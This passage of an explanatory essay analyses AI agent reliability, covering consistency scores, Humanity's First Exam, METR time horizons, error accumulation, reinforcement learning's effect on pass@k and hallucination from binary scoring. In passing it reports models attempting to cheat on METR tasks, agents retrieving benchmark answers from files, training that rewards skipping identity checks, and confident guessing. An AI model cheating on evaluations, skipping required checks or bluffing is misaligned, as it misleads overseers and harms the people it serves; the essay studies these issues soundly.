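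This weakens the finding that smaller models are more consistent, since smaller models usually solve fewer tasks. The finding still has some support, because a score of 0.80 is well above the minimum of 0.44 and the formula doesn't explain the difference. A fairer comparison would look only at tasks a model can solve at least sometimes and measure how often it solves them again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* made a similar comparison and found newer models steadier on the tasks within their reach on nearly every benchmark. The tracker's table shows a similar pattern at the top, where the four most accurate agents have the highest scores in the column, between 0.81 and 0.87.

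The formula may also explain a result on GAIA, which sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency typically rose or fell steadily from one level to the next. One would expect it to be lowest on the middle level, because agents would nearly always solve the easy tasks and nearly always fail the hard ones. The steady trend would follow if a weak agent's chance of success were mostly below one half even on easy tasks, while a strong agent's chance stayed mostly above one half. Harder tasks would then make the weak agent more consistent, by bringing it closer to certain failure, and the strong agent less consistent, by bringing its chance closer to one half.

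The study has limits, most of which the group lists. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each counts for almost 4 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 70% could be as large as 9 points. A small gain in reliability from one model to the next could therefore easily be chance. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and a better one might have made the agents more consistent. Another language model, which makes its own errors, judged the safety breaches. The group set the models' randomness to zero, which may have made the agents look more consistent than those that companies use.

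Faults in a benchmark can also distort a model's reliability scores. When the group compared the 26 sound airline tasks with the full set of 50, nearly every agent was safer and more predictable on the sound ones, because a wrong answer key makes a confident correct answer look overconfident. On GAIA, an audit by Princeton University found that agents could obtain the answers, for example by opening a file that contained them or visiting a website that hosted a copy. The scaffold also lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that involved one. Because those failures were perfectly consistent, they would have counted in the agents' favour. The group fixed these problems before the final version, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

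### Easy questions, sixteen answers

The best agents fail about a fifth of the tasks in the Princeton benchmarks. A test of questions that nearly everyone can answer shows how steady models are when the work is well within their ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is such a test from Google DeepMind. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

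The team started from social media posts sharing absurd mistakes by the latest models and wrote similar new questions, some in text and some with pictures. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Each accepted question became the seed of a family of four. The other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. There are 544 questions in 136 families.

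The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family of four questions only if the model answers every question correctly on all four attempts. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, some the best available and others smaller and faster. When one success in four attempts was enough, almost every model scored near 100%. Scores on family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on the strict score. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's own flagship, scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

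An average strict score of 85.8% is well above what independent errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently every time, would get 16 in a row right with probability 0.97^16, or 61%. The strict scores are higher because errors cluster. With independent errors, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed about 41 of the 136 families, but it failed only about 10. Of its answers, 2.2% were wrong, and nearly all of those must have been in the 10 failed families. It was therefore wrong about 29% of the time in those families and almost never elsewhere.

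The best models therefore resemble the refund agent with fixed failures more than the one with a 60% chance on every request. Someone who knew the bad families could keep them away from the model. These families are also partly recognisable by type, since 73% of wrong answers across the models came from misreading pictures. Faisal reports that errors about position, direction or path made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects 23%. A company that used these models only on text would see far fewer failures than the overall score suggests. But the model still answers correctly most of the time within a bad family, so a customer who tried it once or twice might miss the weakness.

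Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because reasoning further from a wrong count of objects, for example, won't correct the count. Extra computing can therefore make models more reliable at some kinds of work, but forecasts that assume it will do so for every kind are too simple.

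These results don't establish that the models are less dependable than people. According to Faisal, four people independently answered each seed question and averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The best models beat that by 6 or 7 points. Nobody reported how the same people did on 16 attempts, so the test doesn't show whether human errors cluster as the models' do. The comparison also favours people, because the team kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly.

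The test also favours people in another way. To remove questions that were already too easy, the team accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models, all current in May and June 2026, failed it at least once in four attempts. The test therefore contains the easy questions that models are most likely to get wrong, so a score of 85.8% doesn't mean that these models fail one in seven of the easy questions people ordinarily ask them.

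The same selection complicates Google's claim of progress. Google wrote in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, had made "significant progress" on the test over the previous six months. Those six months began about when the team was choosing questions that the models of the day got wrong. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so later models would do better on the test even if they were no more capable. Some of the progress must have come from this effect, and Google's announcement doesn't separate it from the rest.

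Still, the progress may well be real, and it doesn't contradict the Princeton study. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models from their companies in that study, were two of the five that Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions for Humanity's First Exam. The models that now lead the exam came later. The tasks also differ, since GAIA requires tools and many steps, while each exam question takes one reply with no web search or code.

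### The argument from perfect accuracy

A model that got everything right would be perfectly consistent, and also well calibrated if it claimed to be certain. One could therefore argue that reliability is just a high degree of capability, and that measuring it separately is a waste of effort. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection and compare it with one about fairness. A program that classifies people without error can't make more errors about one group than another, so perfect accuracy brings fairness too.

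They answer that the argument holds only at the limit, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to last, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach that limit, two with the same accuracy can differ in how they fail.

Their own data support the last point. Two agents in the tracker have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, but their consistency scores are 0.55 and 0.67. Among the three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80%, consistency of results varies less, from 0.81 to 0.87, which fits the objection, but discrimination still varies from 0.54 to 0.66.

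The point about ever harder benchmarks is weaker. It holds for researchers, who want tests that distinguish the best models, but not for an airline, whose refund rules don't get harder with each new model. On a fixed job, accuracy can approach the limit while the newest benchmarks are still far from solved. Humanity's First Exam is a fair example of this situation, and its results support the objection fairly well. Models that answer 97% of easy questions correctly are quite consistent, more so than they would be if their errors were independent.

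The accuracy a job needs depends on how much a model's errors cluster. To get all 16 answers right in 99% of families, a model would need about 99.94% accuracy on a single attempt if its errors were independent, or about 99.7% if they clustered as GPT-6.2 Astra's do. Both figures are well above the 97.8% that the best model in the test reached on questions most people find trivial. Even at those levels, the remaining errors could still be serious.

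The two studies are consistent with a simple pattern, though they are too few to establish it. When a model first becomes able to do a type of task, its chance of success is somewhere in the middle, where repeated attempts disagree most. As later models succeed more often, their results on that task become steadier, while new and harder tasks enter the middle range. If the pattern holds, reliable performance on a given job would arrive some time after the first impressive demonstration. The delay would be shorter for text than for pictures, and shorter for routine work such as customer service than for open-ended work.

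The delay also depends on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while they were still unreliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that works alone.

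## How errors add up over long tasks, and what that means for forecasts

An agent that handles a single refund reliably may still fail at longer tasks, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Changing a booking might take five steps, but reconciling a month of refunds with the bank's records might take hundreds, and one wrong figure near the start can make everything after it wrong.

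If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99^n. That is 95% for five steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. This is the same arithmetic as for pass^k, applied to the steps of one job instead of repeated attempts. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, which is roughly the rate Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives for trained operators doing simple work, the chance of finishing 100 steps is 90%.

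Repairing errors can help as much as avoiding them. If an agent errs at one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. Agents make few errors on short tasks, so tests on those tasks mostly measure how often an agent errs, not how well it recovers.

### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps is awkward for real work because people disagree about what a step is. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that METR expects the model to complete at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that take an expert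 an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time that the task represents. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

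S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon for any success rate *p*, which is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). That multiplier is 0.322 for 80%, 0.15 for 90%, 0.014 for 99% and 0.0014 for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of 97 minutes, a 99% horizon of about four minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 26 seconds.

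Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR used, with one free parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been repairing their mistakes. Ord also noted that METR had pooled people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern.

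### Why the measured gap is wider

The model fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system of early 2025, fairly well. The table gives METR's values for that system and three later ones on the same older set of tasks. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) relays those for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the half-life model predicts | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
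|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

For Claude Opus 4.5 the prediction is more than three times too long. Part of the reason is the curve METR uses. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as

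S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. METR fits this logistic curve to a model's results on all the tasks and reads both horizons off it. The 80% horizon is then 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. A β of 1 gives a quarter, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. Its success falls away slowly with length. It does well on some very long tasks and fails some short ones.

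We would expect a slow decline like this if tasks that take people equally long differ in difficulty for the agent. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on each of two kinds of job. Half its jobs are tidy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half involve badly documented old software, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall, it succeeds half the time on jobs of about 97 minutes and 80% of the time on jobs of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.32. Most of its failures on short jobs involve the old software, and most of its successes on long jobs come from tidy ones.

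Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate after a reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes with length. A *k* of 1 gives the half-life model, and a lower *k* means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, with most around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. As models improved over the years, *k* hardly changed, and progress came from a lower hazard at every length. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same *k* as the others, despite a very long 50% horizon and an average 80% horizon. He thought noise in the data for a single model might explain it.

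Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because METR observes each task at only one length. In the mixture of tidy and untidy jobs, the hazard is constant within each job, but the fitted *k* would still be below 1. Even a hazard that rises during each task could produce METR's curves if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, then under the half-life model the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Zhao also cites a finding that all runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So METR's agents, like the refund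 agent with fixed failures, tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, which makes a low 80% horizon less of a problem than it seems.

Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate the hazard within tasks and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. The five strongest models in the older data showed signs of a rising hazard, as if errors were building up. This result rests on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the newer data it disappears for the ten strongest models when only tasks that people were actually timed completing are used. Zhao adds that a task's difficulty for an agent may simply grow faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao is the sole author of the preprint and credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics, so the direction of the hazard is best treated as unknown.

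### Newer horizons and METR's warnings

METR moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes, but a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was hard to measure even with the new set. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's Ajeya Cotra explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The set contains few very long tasks, METR has often had to guess how long those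 would take a person, and the best models solve nearly all of the set's tasks. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a low guess of 15 and a high guess of 40. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse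 where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

A forecaster therefore has fairly good estimates of the 50% horizon for models up to late 2025, but something closer to lower bounds for the best models since. The 80% horizon depends on shorter tasks, and METR has more of those, so its current tasks can still measure the 80% horizon when the 50% horizon is too long for them to measure.

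### Whether agents recover from their own errors

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to track how errors accumulate step by step. Mittal, a Microsoft engineer working independently, gave nine models four kinds of artificial task that a program could check exactly. In three of them, the model had to keep running balances for several accounts, follow a variable through a series of changes, or apply a list of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each point to find the next. Tasks ranged from 2 to 32 steps, except the chain, which stopped at 16 because the budget ran out.

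Seven of the nine models completed every two-step chain. At 16 steps, the best model succeeded a third of the time and four never succeeded. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, completed every chain of two or four steps, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with 16. Testing it only on chains of up to four steps would have made it look completely reliable.

Mittal reports that reliability per step rose only weakly with model size (a correlation of 0.36). Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Giving the models a shortened record of their earlier work, which companies often do to save money, made them deteriorate faster.

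The study has several weaknesses. The correlation of 0.36 comes from six open models, and if each counts once, it could easily be chance. All the success rates for the chain task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably reflects about 15 runs. An accumulation of errors can't explain why one model succeeded on 20% of two-step chains but 53% of four-step ones. The three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were all small and well behind the systems of 2026.

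The fall in accuracy within a run may partly reflect the study's design. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5 and then does every later sum correctly, its balance is still wrong at step 30, so one mistake may be counted many times. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks also don't follow from the stated rate. An average reliability of 0.61 per step gives a success rate of about 2% over eight steps, but the paper gives 42%. The higher figure may come from averaging the separate curves of strong and weak models, which would be the mixture effect again. The study does show that older models rarely recover from an error on tasks with no outside signal that something was wrong, but it can't show whether the best current agents do.

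There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. For METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. The later model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The later model still struggled when it got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Both models are now old, and reading transcripts gives only an impression of how well a model recovers, not a rate that could be tracked.

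OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of agents provide a more recent, indirect test. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Under the half-life model, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks should mean about 21% on the longer ones. The actual 35% is well above that, and the agents also did much better than the model predicts in March.

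A Weibull curve through each pair of figures gives a *k* of about 0.47 in March and 0.44 in the autumn. On this rough estimate, the agents became much less likely to fail at tasks of any length, while the shape of the decline hardly changed. Ord found the same pattern in METR's data. If recovery were improving faster than everything else, we would expect the decline to flatten, but it barely has. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, and two points aren't enough to distinguish better recovery from an easier mix of tasks.

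### Turning the gap into a delay

If all of a model family's horizons lengthen at the same pace, the gap between them becomes a delay. The time until the 80% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon is

delay = log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon) × doubling time

Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how long models take to go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time. The tasks it could complete 80% of the time were a quarter as long as those it could complete 50% of the time. Closing that gap takes two doublings of task length, and METR's estimate of the doubling time was then seven months. If a model could do a task half the time in early 2025, a later model should therefore do it 80% of the time 14 months afterwards.

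Horizons have since lengthened faster. Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year, and OpenAI estimates 16.4. These rates imply a similar doubling time of 3.7 to 4.3 months.

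If the doubling time is four months, the 3.4-doubling delay for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 14 months. The table extends this calculation to higher success rates using three different curves.

| Success rate needed | Half-life model | Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 | Logistic curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
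| 99.9% | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 5.7 years |

These delays start when a system first succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If the doubling time went back to seven months, each would be 75% longer.

The calculation supports the view that reliability follows capability, provided the 50% and 80% horizons lengthen together. Kwa and colleagues found that they did, with doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. Ord's observation that *k* hardly changes also suggests this, because *k* alone determines the ratio of the two horizons on a Weibull curve. The four models on the older set of tasks provide less support. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double.

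That divergence may have been temporary, or a result of the particular tasks used. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. That would mean the 80% horizon grew about ninefold within half a year, though the task set changed, so the comparison is uncertain. The parallel lines seem a reasonable first guess over a year or more, but the delay could be off by a factor of two over a few months or for a single model.

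### Why the calculation may fail at 99.9%

Nobody has measured a 99.9% horizon. Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon with their data. To be 95% sure that an agent fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, but METR's newer set has 228 tasks.

Estimates of 99% horizons are extrapolations, not measurements, and they disagree. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives about four minutes, while the logistic curve through its two published horizons gives about seven seconds. Ord found that logistic and Weibull curves fitted METR's data almost equally well but gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20. He concluded that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

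All these curves also assume that the chance of success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may be wrong because some errors don't depend on length. An agent may misread a picture or misunderstand an ambiguous request in the first second. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of the answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam, where each question takes a person moments, so it has no 99% horizon on questions like those. If such errors don't become rarer as horizons lengthen, reaching 99.9% reliability could be delayed indefinitely, and people would have to remove the errors one kind at a time.

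In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who used to run the team behind Tesla's self-driving software, described improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which each further nine (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. Rabanser and colleagues expect the same of AI agents. They therefore reject a straight-line forecast from the recent trend in agents' reliability scores, which would bring agents to 100% within three years.

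A march of nines is compatible with the delay calculation. In the half-life model, each extra nine divides the horizon by ten, and making up the loss takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the present pace. With a *k* of 0.6, it takes 22 months. Karpathy's view differs from a forecast based on the horizon trend mainly over whether the nines will keep arriving at that rate. His experience is with self-driving cars, where after years of engineering the remaining failures mostly happened in rare situations that the system had not met before. Success on software tasks may improve more smoothly, since developers can create practice tasks and check the answers automatically.

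### How forecasters use the horizons

METR uses the 50% level as its headline measure because it can estimate that level most robustly. Critics have objected to this choice from the start. *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an essay in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to rating a task's difficulty by the time people need, and an AI system by the tasks it gets right half the time. One of METR's tasks, writing software that processes payments and avoids duplicates, takes experts almost 24 hours on average. An AI system that fails at this task half the time is of little use to a company that can't tell which attempts failed.

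The objection matters a great deal for judging what a system can do now, but less for judging the speed of progress. If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, choosing the stricter one delays every forecast date by the same amount without changing the rate of progress. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accepts that the two improve at a similar rate but argues that even the 80% figures encourage too much confidence. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes the fact that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. At the refund desk, a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, so an agent's horizon there is probably shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks.

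Some forecasters have adopted the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) to forecast it. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid takeoff in AI, also drew a curve for 80% success. One reply to tdo's post read that curve as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached only 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. If the four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is right, the curve reached four hours only a few months too early.

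Naam objects that none of this matches real work. Using figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He says estimates from METR's trend are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one, and the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times longer. He also says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

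Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks also don't fit well with Naam's account of slow growth. If *k* is between 0.45 and 0.6, the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to horizons becoming about three to four times longer in roughly seven months, which is close to METR's trend.

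The 80% horizon also seems to be much shorter than the 50% horizon in real work. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is roughly a tenth of that, and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same ratio on METR's older tasks. If this is right, METR's tasks overstate how long a job agents can do, but give a fair idea of how much shorter it must be for agents to do it dependably. A forecaster could then still assume that the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, but expect both to reach it later.

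Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between capability and reliability could be one reason why AI agents have not affected jobs as quickly as people predicted for systems this capable. By the rough estimates in the delay table, a job that can tolerate one failure in 100, with nobody checking, would come within reach two to four years after a system first managed half of the tasks in it, and after years of news reports that AI could do the job.

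They offer this as a hunch about one of several barriers, and the evidence so far doesn't separate it from the others. If unreliability holds agents back, they should spread fastest where people can easily check the work, and programming fits that pattern. But developers have also trained their models hardest on programming, because a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's agents complete 79% of the tasks its researchers give them in monitoring training runs, but 25% of those in writing code to run finished models. Both are technical work at the same company, so the delay before agents become dependable may vary as much between similar tasks as between occupations.

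## Which errors training removes and which it leaves

Training raises a model's average score on practice tasks, so errors that lower the score become rarer, while errors that don't affect it can persist or become more common. Suppose the airline trains its refund agent on old requests and gives it a point for each correct payment. Wrong payments will become less frequent, but skipped identity checks may not, because the agent gets the point whether or not it does the check. If the checks sometimes go wrong and prevent a correct payment, training may make skipping them more common.

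*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) repeated the same reinforcement learning run and compared the resulting models to test what happens to behaviour that earns no reward. The models differed far more in whether they admitted a failed attempt than in how well they did the task. Runs that continued from the same half-trained model also diverged. So a developer whose model admits its failures can't assume that the next training run will produce a model that does the same, even with the same recipe.

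### Turning occasional success into regular success

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. Each attempt earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or helps it solve the same ones more often. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others, with up to 256 attempts at each.

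| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@1 divided by pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 0.15 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 0.37 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 0.44 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often an attempt succeeds on the problems the model can solve at all. This rate tripled, while the number of problems the model could solve fell slightly. On another benchmark, Yue and colleagues counted how many problems had each success rate. After training, more problems had a rate near 100%, fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly 0, so the model had become more like the refund agent with fixed failures.

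A model with 256 attempts might get some answers right by luck. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems from AIME, an American competition. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems the untrained model answered correctly, and for four of six the trained model answered correctly. So luck explains some of the successes but not most.

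Part of the gain in pass@1 comes from the model learning to give coherent answers in the right format. Yue and colleagues gave the untrained model no example answers, and it often replied in the wrong format or with nonsense. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting changed first in training and reasoning improved more slowly. Even after training, the model solved only 28% of problems on a single attempt, although the untrained model could solve 69% given enough attempts.

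Later work mostly agrees that training raises pass@1. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts before training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in factual recall, where one or two attempts after training did as well as 16 to 32 before.

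The disagreement is about pass@k for large *k*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, and concluded flatly that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. The model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole loss may be one problem. Yue and colleagues' own results are also less uniform than their summary. Across the six versions of reinforcement learning they tried, pass@256 on the 821 test problems ended slightly above the untrained model's for three and slightly below it for the other three.

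The loss seems to depend on what the model practises. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made a model able to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times in a row, but as training went on, it could no longer solve more and more of the other problems. Pass@256 rose when the model learned only from problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts. Practice on problems it already solved fairly often tended to lower pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond its limit before the reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new kinds of solution from a stronger model's worked answers.

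Agents may differ from models that answer in one go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. Out of 300 test problems, it solved 251 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 243 before training, while pass@1 hardly changed. Training therefore increased capability with little change in reliability, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The evidence is thin, though. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had not covered, three became solvable and three stopped being so, which must be mostly chance. On the other 200 problems, ten became solvable and two stopped being so.

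*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of this debate, concludes that training makes a model more consistent at what it can already do and may teach it new things near the edge of its ability. If that is right, then on work that a program can check, reinforcement learning should close much of the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it usually does. It would help less with tasks the model never gets right, where progress depends more on pre-training or a better teacher.

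### Why models guess

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is why models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

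The errors begin in pre-training. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Later training could avoid these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know." The researchers argue that it mostly doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for that answer.

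Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models both know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The second always guesses, and on average it gets 10 of the 40 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 70. Developers who choose between them by score will pick the second, even though it makes more false statements.

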